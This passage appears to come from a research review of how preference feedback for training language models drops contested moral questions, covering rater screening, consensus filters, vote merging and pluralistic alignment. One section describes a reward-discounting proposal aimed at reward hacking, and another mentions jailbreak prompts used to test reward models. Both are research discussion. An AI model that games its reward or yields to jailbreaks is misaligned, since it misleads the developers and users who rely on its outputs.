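The simulations drew on the October 2024 kidney-allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues. Participants departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on average in controversial scenarios, and more often when they found the decision hard. The standard deviation was about 14 to 15 percentage points, so some people were almost perfectly consistent and others changed their answers often. For many participants, the estimated weights on the patients' features also varied from session to session.

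In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, usually about two days apart. Eight features described each patient, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

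On average, participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. Participants who considered more features changed their answers more often.

Models fitted separately to each person's answers in each session showed patterns that resemble the simulated failures. About half the participants gave relatively steady answers and came to rely more on their most important feature, like the simulated people who simplified their priorities. Another 55 gave unsteady answers but had fairly stable fitted weights, which looks more like response noise. The remaining 153 gave unsteady answers and had weights that shifted considerably between sessions, as they would under preference noise or a real change of mind. A model trained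 on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on average for this last group than for people whose answers and weights were both steady.

The researchers divided participants at the median, so the sizes of these groups are little evidence of how common each kind of wavering is. Shifting weights are also ambiguous evidence, because eight weights fitted to only 60 noisy answers will differ somewhat each time, even if the person's priorities stay the same. Agreement between a person's session models did fall as the time between sessions grew, which suggests some real change, but the correlation was only −0.12.

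Keswani, Cousins and colleagues argue that choices alone rarely reveal why someone started choosing differently. A person who ends up using only one feature may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. In the first case a developer should trust the earlier answers, and in the second the later ones. The people with shifting weights also answered faster than the 55 people with stable weights, so some of them may have been careless rather than ambivalent.

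Both kinds of simulated noise would average out around a person's usual view. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leans systematically in a particular direction. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that some answers reflect no opinion and that people construct others on the spot. However, removing inconsistent raters could also remove people who have thought about the question and are torn.

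### Active questions with real people

Real people did benefit from active questions in a study of hospital policy. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 online workers to compare policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 policies differed in outcomes such as the life-years saved and each age group's chance of getting a bed. Participants answered ten questions chosen by an active rule and ten chosen at random, in either order, with three short puzzles in between to clear their memory. Finally, they compared the policy recommended from the active questions with the one recommended from the random questions.

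Of the 155 people who had a preference between the two recommendations, 94 chose the active one and 61 the random one. The active rule had this modest but statistically significant advantage even though it used a weighted sum, the kind of model that Keswani and colleagues warn may be wrong for moral judgements.

The study used a worst-case rule, not BALD, to choose questions. For each possible question, the rule assumes the least helpful answer and the least favourable weights consistent with the answers so far. The system then asks the question that guarantees the best recommendation under those assumptions, with some allowance for inconsistent answers. Making a good recommendation is also easier than fully describing someone's values, because the system only has to find a policy the person likes. The study was designed not to repeat questions, so it can't show whether active selection helped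 ambivalent people less than decided ones.

Other researchers ask for more than choices. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), participants spent five minutes in an open-ended exchange with a system that tried to learn when, if ever, they thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The participant and the model then separately judged the same new cases. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method for expressing and editing a model's inferences in ordinary language. As part of this method, it fitted models to 450 people's choices between everyday moral dilemmas, using dimensions such as moral integrity and social harmony. Methods like these could let a person explain that they had changed their mind, which a choice between A and B can't convey.

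### From one torn person to a divided crowd

Selection rules tend to pick the comparisons on which a person wavers most. The SVM rule picks the comparison with the smallest estimated utility gap. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used the same quantity to measure how difficult a comparison was for each participant, and found that people's answers became less consistent as the gap shrank. BALD also favours near-ties until its estimate of the gap is precise. But discovering that someone is torn doesn't improve measured accuracy, because the SVM always predicts one choice or the other.

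None of these experiments applies active learning to the pooled answers of people who disagree. Two raters with firm, opposite views on assisted dying would each resemble the ideal simulated person, with stable weights and few errors. Active learning should therefore work well if each rater has a separate model, but difficulty arises when a single model has to fit both.

The preference-noise simulation covers one version of that problem. A person who draws new weights for every question produces the same data as a crowd in which a different person answers each question, if the crowd's weights follow the same bell curve. In that case, active selection from anonymous, pooled votes predicts choices about as well as random selection. But Keswani and colleagues report accuracy and the error in the weights, not which comparisons each rule chose, so we can't tell whether BALD avoided the ones that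 divided the crowd. A bell curve also assumes that most people are near the average. If a population splits into two firm camps over assisted dying, the average weights could describe almost nobody in it.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues also found that participants agreed with each other much less on the comparisons that individuals answered less consistently.

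## Where else do contested cases drop out of the feedback?

Developers can lose contested cases at every stage of collecting and using feedback. They have screened raters for agreement, thrown out moral scenarios that divided people, shown raters responses that all express similar values, and merged split votes into a single label. Several of these losses occurred in datasets whose makers chose prompts without an acquisition function, so information seeking can't explain them. None of the studies compares the loss it found with the loss an acquisition function would cause, so it is unclear which matters most.

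### Choosing the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the language model InstructGPT and chose them partly for agreeing with its own researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four selection criteria. The first two were agreement with the researchers on flagging sensitive text and on ranking model responses by quality, each with a rough cutoff of 75%. Sensitive text meant anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as political or judgemental content. The other two criteria were how well candidates wrote responses to delicate prompts and which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. OpenAI added the last one so that the team would cover a broad range of topics.

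The 75% cutoff is demanding. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons between summaries. On comparisons that hard, the cutoff could exclude some of the researchers.

How strongly this screening selects for values depends on the test questions. Suppose two candidates each match the researchers on 80% of ordinary questions, but on contested questions the first always agrees with the researchers and the second never does. If 10% of the questions are contested, they score 82% and 72%, and only the first passes. If 1% are contested, they score 80.2% and 79.2%, and both pass. Only 1.1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement, so a ranking test built from similar prompts probably selected only weakly for values. The sensitivity test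 could have selected for them more strongly, because OpenAI deliberately included sensitive text in it.

The screening didn't produce an unusually like-minded team. The chosen raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. But these figures cover all kinds of prompts, so the chosen raters could still have had a narrower range of views on moral ones. Recruitment can also narrow the range. Of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or over, which is a limited age range for questions about the end of life.

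According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), raters are typically screened for agreement with each other and with experts. Filters for careless raters can also exclude minority opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing spammers, who answer without doing the task. Most spammers' answers were statistically similar to those of careful raters, so the filters sometimes removed people with minority opinions instead. With most methods, removing more raters reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately.

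It is hard to tell whether the leading companies still screen raters for agreement. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found details of how OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT but no further details for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

### Choosing the questions

The ETHICS dataset is an early example of a consensus filter. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected more than 130,000 examples to test whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements. Several workers relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. For the longer scenarios, which came from a Reddit forum, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics, giving mercy killing and capital punishment as examples, so they would have left out the question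 about the dying father. This filter excludes contested questions more completely than a low information-gain score does, because a larger labelling budget would not bring them back.

The filter makes sense in a test, which needs answers that most people accept. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that ETHICS is too small to teach a model ethics soundly. They kept about 1,000 scenarios that had split voters, to test whether models could detect disagreement. The three models they tested ranked a split scenario as more uncertain than a clear one 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ETHICS therefore shows how a consensus filter works, but it isn't evidence that developers trained chatbots on filtered moral questions.

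Consensus filters are still in use. For *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), two native speakers judged each item and a third tried to settle any differences. If the first two judgements could not be reconciled, the researchers replaced the item with a new one. This keeps the dataset at its planned size, so readers can't tell from the item count that anything was removed.

Safety rules can also remove contested questions. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked raters for HelpSteer2, Nvidia's public dataset for training reward models, to flag unsafe content, including bias and stereotyping. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found disputes about safety in their MultiPref sample but none in their HelpSteer2 sample.

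The team also grouped prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled equally from each. This worked in the opposite direction, giving rare topics more than their natural share. If assisted dying had formed its own topic, this method would have favoured it without estimating uncertainty.

### Writing the responses

Raters can express a view only if the responses differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that language models' responses often don't. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had curated three of the responses, two with opposing values and one balanced. The fourth was a standard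 response from a Llama model.

The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices clustered near the middle, but many people were clearly on one side or the other.

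Almost all the English responses from 21 language models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. That figure leaves out the times when people chose the standard Llama response, so it may overstate how many people wanted something different. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was a survival response 30% of the time. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably make the values more varied.

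If all 16 responses to the question about the dying father support his right to choose, none of the 120 possible pairs includes the view that a doctor should never end a life, so no acquisition function can select a comparison between the two views.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling. Normally, a developer draws each response independently. If each draw has a probability $q$ of expressing traditional values, the chance of getting at least one such response in $n$ draws is

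$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 4%, four draws succeed about 15% of the time, and it takes 23 draws to reach 60%. Negatively correlated sampling instead makes a second response of the same kind less likely once the set contains one. It works as follows:

1. The developer asks one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", with a marker before each. The instruction doesn't name any particular values.
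2. The model writes the responses in sequence, so the earlier ones influence the later ones. After a secular response, the instruction makes another secular response less likely.
3. The developer splits the text at the markers and shows the responses to a rater, whose choice can now reveal a preference between values.

With this method, 60% of sets included a traditional response and 53% included a survival response. To check whether the added variety made values easier to learn, the researchers had an AI judge pick the responses closest to a chosen value, then trained models on those choices. Models trained on independently sampled responses, even from 21 different models, expressed the value better than the originals only about half the time. Models trained on negatively correlated samples from a single model did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge chose the training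 examples and graded the results, the experiment tests whether the responses made learning possible, not whether real raters' votes would have taught the same values.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters. The dataset keeps each person's answers separate, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can estimate vote shares on those prompts. The method is only a partial remedy, since 40% of the sets in the test still had no traditional response. The test used everyday prompts, and models may offer more or less variety on openly moral questions.

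### Dropping close calls and low agreement

Developers often discard the least decisive ratings after collecting them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's raters marked their preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and that Meta trained only on ratings in the top two categories. This removes weak preferences but keeps conflicts between raters. A rater who is torn about assisted dying might call one response slightly better, and Meta would discard that rating. Ratings from two people with firm, opposite views would both stay in the data.

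HelpSteer2's filter targets disagreement between raters. At least three people scored each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and two more joined if the scores differed by more than two points. Wang, Dong and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most, removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others, and then cut the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining scores still differed by more than two points. In total, the team and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations, and agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.791. The researchers acknowledge that some of the differences came from personal preference, and they chose the two-point threshold as a compromise.

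An evenly split moral question could look unanimous after this process. Suppose raters who accept assisted dying give reply A a 4 and reply B a 0, and opponents do the reverse. Among any five raters, at least three must be on the same side. Their scores match exactly, so the pair stays in the dataset and the process discards any opposing ratings. If two thirds of the population favours reply A, there is a 21% chance that most of the five raters prefer reply B. The dataset would then show unanimous support for the minority view. The final cut would remove the pair only if earlier checks had left too few ratings for three to match.

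Nvidia followed a similar procedure for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, in which raters compared two responses on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the three most similar ratings and excluded the pair of responses if those ratings still differed by more than two points. They took such a difference as a sign that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. They also excluded a pair if any rater marked it as having no valid response. One rater who rejected both replies about the dying father could therefore remove the question.

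Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the public dataset, but the team left them out when training reward models. The number of such ties may depend on who employs the raters. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear preferences. Raters at Translated, the company that handled the multilingual prompts, gave more answers near the middle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might have trained its raters to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

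Other recent filters rely on a model's scores. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only pairs whose reward gap exceeds a set margin, then takes the pairs with the largest gaps, up to four per instruction. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removes pairs when a separate reward model scores the rejected reply higher, which improved results on almost all benchmarks for both models tested. Many of the original labels came from AI judges, so the filter may have removed real errors. But if the labels came from people who were evenly split between replies A and B, and the reward model scored A higher, the filter would delete every vote for B.

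In larger datasets, people may not judge the pairs at all. In the second stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models and a reward model labelled and filtered tens of millions of pairs without human annotation. People's disagreements could affect that stage only through what the models had learned from earlier human data.

### Merging the votes

When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. In OpenAI's summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is an improvement if the researchers' judgement is the standard and labellers disagree because some of them made mistakes. On a moral question, agreement with researchers is weaker evidence that a label is right.

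Merging votes also exaggerates the majority across similar questions. Suppose two thirds of people favour the permissive reply to each of many questions about assisted dying. If one rater answers each question, about 67% of the labels will be permissive. If three raters answer and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the share rises to 74%, and with five raters it rises to 79%. The gap in reward between the two replies that fits these labels grows from about 0.7 to 1.05 and then to 1.33. Using more raters per question makes the exaggeration worse unless the developer keeps the vote counts.

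Strong disagreement between raters is common enough that it matters when a majority label hides it. In Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, though most of the disagreements were not moral.

Researchers have other ways to settle disagreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses how researchers report on their annotators, has categories that include an expert's decision, a third annotator, discussion until people agree, and votes weighted by reliability. Each of these also produces a single label. Another category, soft labels, keeps the distribution of answers.

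In some datasets, only one person judges each prompt, so no votes are lost by merging. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, this is true of PRISM and of Anthropic's early dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. But a single vote can't show whether the prompt was contested.

### Discounting disputed rewards

Even if disputed ratings survive until the final stage of training, a developer can reduce their influence there. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes giving an action a lower score if raters disagree about it. The purpose is to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards in ways its designers didn't intend. The adjusted score is

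$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the action's average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the spread of estimates across an ensemble of models, and $\sigma_h$ is the spread of raters' scores. Singha treats $\sigma_m$ as epistemic uncertainty and $\sigma_h$ as aleatoric. With the main settings, $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$.

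Suppose the models agree, but half the raters give reply A a score of 4 and the other half give it 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 2, so the adjusted score is 0.67. An evasive reply that everyone rates at 1 keeps its score of 1. The system would learn to give the evasive reply even though reply A has twice the average rating.

In Singha's tests, the discount did reduce reward hacking. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that offered misleading rewards, it cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learning method. In a separate test of the components, trap visits fell from 16.2 to 4 with the ensemble's spread alone, to 9 with the raters' spread alone, and to about zero with both.

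We can learn little about moral disagreement from these results, because Singha simulated the three raters and made one of them especially erratic about the traps. This setup made disagreement a sign of a bad reward. The tests used grids and simulated robots, with no human raters or language models. The reported alignment gap is also inconsistent with Singha's definition, which is the difference between the observed and true returns. Those returns were 9.1 and −4.0, so the gap should be 13.1, but Singha gives it as 3.2. The method is a proposal, and Singha gives no evidence that developers of language models use it.

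### Comparing these losses with question selection

If the labelling budget is small, an acquisition function could exclude more contested prompts than any single filter. Suppose a pool contains 16,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are contested, and the developer can label only 1,000. As a rough guide, assume the chance of getting opposing responses to a contested prompt equals the chance of getting a traditional response in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' test. Independent sampling would then produce opposing responses for 150 of the contested prompts, and negatively correlated sampling would do so for 600. The table shows how many of these prompts would reach raters.

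| How the developer selects prompts | Independent sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that avoids contested questions completely | 0 | 0 |
| Random selection | 9 | 38 |
| A rule that selects usable contested questions first | 150 | 600 |
| No selection, with enough money to label the whole pool | 150 | 600 |

The selection rule matters more than the way the model writes responses when the budget is small, but if there is enough money to label everything, the rule makes no difference and only the responses limit what the feedback can cover. The experiments on acquisition functions have not shown that any rule in use avoids contested questions completely, which would be an extreme case.

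An acquisition function can leave a question unasked, but merging also discards part of the answer when a question is asked. If the developer kept only the majority's choice, there would be no record of how people had split, even if a rule had sent all 600 contested questions to raters.

None of these studies ran the same pool of prompts through each step separately, with and without an acquisition function, so we can't quantify this comparison. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 selected prompts by topic, language or complexity, so their filters show what developers can lose without information seeking, but not how much an acquisition function would add to that loss. The 10% that HelpSteer2 lost to low agreement doesn't measure the loss of moral questions either, because Wang, Dong and colleagues don't break it down by topic.

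## What is lost when disagreement is missing from the feedback?

If feedback contains no disagreement, developers can't tell how many people reject an answer, who they are or how strongly they object. Several experiments have measured part of this loss, finding that models trained on each rater's labels predict individual judgements better than models trained on merged labels, and sometimes predict the majority better too. But these experiments mostly merged votes on questions that people had already answered, and the one that dropped disputed cases also dropped most of its training data. The harm from never asking people contested moral questions is therefore still largely inferred.

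### The case against a single correct label

Perspectivism is the position that datasets and models should keep raters' differing judgements rather than merge them into one correct label. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue for it over the usual majority vote, which treats anyone outside the majority as mistaken.

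Majority labels can also misrepresent individual raters' judgments. In a study of emotion recognition that Cabitza and colleagues cite, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In another, 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images.

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect labels from as many raters as they can, and may let raters give several labels or state how confident they are, but can still combine everything into one label. In the strong version, they keep all the labels when they train and test the model. The simplest way to do this is to copy each item once for every label it received. If six raters choose the permissive reply about the dying father and four choose the other, the pair becomes ten training examples,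 and a reward model can learn a reward gap of about 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring the permissive reply. Under the weak version, the same ten votes could become a single label for the permissive reply.

Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, surveyed 37 perspectivist works, many of them on toxic or offensive language. They asked researchers not to publish datasets with only merged labels. They also point out that researchers often train models on disagreement but test them against merged labels. Such a test gives a model no credit for predicting minority views.

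Perspectivism doesn't suit every dataset. Frenda and colleagues describe Paul Röttger and colleagues' distinction between descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views, and prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a set rule. Under a prescriptive scheme, disagreement is a sign that the rule is unclear or that someone has misapplied it. A developer could write a rule for questions about assisted dying and train raters to follow it. The model would then behave consistently, but the labels wouldn't show how many people reject the rule.

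### One output per rater

Copying an item once per label preserves how many people disagree but not who they are. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) models each rater separately. A shared language model turns each text into 768 numbers, and a small layer for each rater turns those numbers into the probability that the rater would apply the label. Training compares each layer's output with that rater's labels and ignores items the rater never saw. Each label adjusts the shared model and the layer of the rater who gave it, but not the other raters' layers.

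The system can then predict how every rater would label a new text. It takes the majority of these predictions as its verdict and estimates disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of raters predicted to apply the label.

Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 social-media posts that 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. They measured F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. The model with one output per rater scored 59.5 at predicting the majority label and took 22 minutes to train, compared with 57.3 and 21 minutes for a model trained on majority labels. Separate models for each rater took 158 minutes to train and scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts.

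Training a model on each rater's labels instead of the majority label helps it predict the majority label. Davani and colleagues attribute this to different raters judging different posts. Two posts can contain the same phrase and get opposite majority labels because one went to stricter raters. A model trained on merged labels has to treat that contradiction as noise, while a model with a separate output for each rater can account for it as a difference between raters.

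The spread of the predictions also tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. This helps somewhat in distinguishing disagreement from the model's own uncertainty. But separate outputs may not be necessary for this, since a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well.

The method needs many labels from each rater. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, with 82 raters, it beat majority training for only two of six emotions. Some raters had never labelled an example of a given emotion, so their outputs had no examples of it to learn from. With only the 53 raters who had more than 1,000 labels, the method did better on four of the six emotions, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the need for data by grouping raters who tend to agree and training one output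 per group. This did better than both majority labels and one output per rater.

Leaving out contested questions would also do the most direct damage to models with rater-specific outputs. If the training data contained only questions on which everyone agreed, all the outputs would learn from the same answers. The model would then predict agreement about assisted dying too, even if its developers had carefully recorded who gave each label.

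### Choosing whose judgement counts

Once a model predicts each rater's ratings separately, someone has to decide how to combine the predictions. A majority vote gives the most weight to whichever group supplied the most raters. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) have the developer make this choice explicitly by specifying a jury, for example twelve seats, half of them for women and a quarter for each of four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the new item, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

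The make-up of the jury alone can decide the outcome. Suppose 95% of one group and 5% of another would accept the permissive reply about the dying father. A jury with eight seats for the first group and four for the second accepts it by 65% to 35% on average. If the developer swaps the seats, the jury rejects it by the same margin. The system can also search for the smallest change of jury that would reverse a decision. A model that outputs only "60% of people would call this toxic" can't be used to test either kind of change, because it doesn't identify who the 60% are.

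Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as the raters behind a large existing dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels. It also predicted the merged labels better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41.

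So merging the labels made the standard model much worse at representing particular people, and the choice of people changed about one decision in seven. Whether the changed decisions were better depends on who ought to have a say. Merged labels can also hide a model's errors from its developers. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored a nearly perfect 0.95 against majority labels, where guessing gives 0.5, but only 0.73 once the researchers took other raters' labels into account.

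### Tests of predicting disagreement

Since 2021, researchers have run a competition called Learning With Disagreements, in which teams try to predict the different labels people give the same data. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the organisers' report on the third edition, the first edition included only one subjective task, judging humour. The third had four datasets, on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, but drew fewer teams than the second.

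*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, explains the two tasks. In the soft-label task, a system predicts what share of raters will give each label. In the perspectivist task, it predicts a particular rater's label from examples of that person's earlier labels and, optionally, demographic information.

For datasets with a numerical scale, the organisers score soft labels by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. Suppose raters use a scale from −5 to 5, and half of them choose each extreme. A system that predicts everyone will choose 0 gets the average right, but its Wasserstein distance is 5, the worst possible for a prediction in the middle of the scale. The score therefore distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one, which a single reward can't do.

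Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that a language model can effectively predict individual raters' labels from examples in its prompt, without retraining. This takes much less work than training an output for each rater, but it still requires a record of how each person labelled earlier items. None of the competition's four datasets is about moral questions, so the results don't show how well someone's other answers predict their view of assisted dying.

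### How pooled comparisons hide a strong objection

Most reward models have no variable for the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of votes each response wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair equally often.

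Three possible replies to the user whose father is dying show what this leaves out. One urges the user to help arrange the death, one sets out the main moral views, and one is too vague to be useful. The table shows how good each group thinks each reply is. Raters always vote for the reply they think is better.

| Reply | Majority (70% of raters) | Minority (30%) | Average value | Average share of votes |
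|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges assisted death | 2 | −10 | −1.6 | 70% |
| Sets out the views | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% |

The reply that urges assisted death wins 70% of the votes against each of the others, so it has the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry model gives it a score of 1.82, compared with 1.66 for the reply that sets out the views and zero for the vague one. Yet this reply has by far the lowest average value, because the minority finds it appalling. A comparison records only which reply a rater prefers, so the value the minority assigns to this reply could be −1 or −1,000 instead of −10 without changing any votes.

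No training method could recover the difference from these votes. If the minority's value were −1, the same reply would have the highest average, at 1.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context don't always contain enough information to rank responses by average value. They also warn against assuming that the average is always the right standard, since it can give great power to people with extreme preferences.

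Their hypothetical example concerns the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. In it, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and would rather read about something else. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the well-off users slightly but could deprive poorer students of their chance to afford college.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to vote insincerely. In the example of the three replies, raters who favour the reply urging assisted death could vote for the vague reply over the one that sets out the views. This would increase their favourite's lead over its nearest rival from 5 percentage points to 20.

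The result changes if a selection rule avoids the contested comparisons. All raters prefer the reply that sets out the views to the vague one, but they split 70–30 on each of the other two pairs. If they compare each split pair less than half as often as the agreed pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the reply that sets out the views first. Avoiding disagreement happens to protect the minority here, but if the minority's objection were mild, the same avoidance would replace the best reply with a slightly worse one. The developer couldn't tell these cases apart, because the votes would be identical.

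Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Their reward models predict a range of values for each response, which should be wide when hidden context affects the votes. They tested the models on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. One version attributed 11% of the variation in value to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness data, 23% when trained on the harmlessness data, and 47% when trained on both without a record of which set each comparison came from.

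The researchers measured the effect of hiding the raters' instructions by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response and judged it by the bottom of the range did so for 13%, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging by the bottom of the range makes sense when low scores signal danger. On a moral question, it would favour whichever reply offends nobody, much like the discount for disputed rewards that Singha proposed.

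### Three aims for a plural model

How much contested data a developer needs depends on what the model should do with disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, separates three aims that researchers often treat as one.

Overton pluralism, named after the range of positions the public will consider (the Overton window), means showing the range of views people support. If asked about the dying father, the model would present the main positions on assisted dying. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective. For example, the user might say that the family is Catholic and ask for advice that fits their faith. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some population would. If two thirds of Britons would say that assisted dying is permissible, the model would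 give that answer about two thirds of the time.

| Aim | Contested data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of views | A set of positions that real people support or find defensible, with a record of who proposed and checked them | The model leaves out a view, or invents one that nobody holds |
| Adapt to a stated view | Judgements from people who hold that view, including on questions where they agree with everyone else | The model follows a stereotype of the group |
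| Match the distribution | Vote shares from a representative sample of a named population | The model gets the proportions wrong or never gives a rare answer |

The three aims require different numbers of people. A random sample of 59 people has a 95% chance of including at least one who holds a view shared by 5% of the population. That may be enough to discover the view, though other people would have to confirm that it is defensible. Estimating an even split to within five percentage points takes about 385 people per question. The three or so raters typical of preference datasets are far too few for such an estimate, even if the developer keeps every vote.

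When a model is supposed to adapt to a stated view, a large change in its answers can be mistaken for success. Suppose 40% of a religious group consider assisted dying acceptable, and the model calls it acceptable in 60% of its answers by default. If mentioning the group's religion lowers that to 5%, the answers have moved in the right direction but are now off by 35 points instead of 20. A developer who has never asked members of the group what they think can't detect the error.

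A model can match a population's overall answers and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same answer. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts the overall 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

If raters never see questions about assisted dying, the developer has no vote shares to match. Adapting to a stated view may still work to some extent if people's answers on related subjects, such as abortion, predict their views on assisted dying. Showing the range of views probably depends least on raters' votes, because published arguments already contain the main positions, but people would still need to check which positions are defensible.

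Covering the range of views is also the least studied aim. The survey found 29 works that pursued one of the aims and measured success against a real population. Some did so in more than one way, which gave 38 cases. Of these, 18 concerned matching a distribution, 16 concerned adapting to a view, and only four concerned the range of views. None of the four checked whether a model covered the views found within a particular country or social group.

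### Harm shown and harm inferred

To show that missing contested cases cause harm, an experiment would have to remove those cases, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models. The closest attempt is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), in which Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five responses that a chatbot without safety training gave to gender-related prompts, and rated every response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

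About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and their ratings of the same quality differed in 85.3% of cases. This figure counts even "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings. By comparison, three people choosing at random from five options would differ 96% of the time. The figure doesn't show how many of the differences came from conflicting values.

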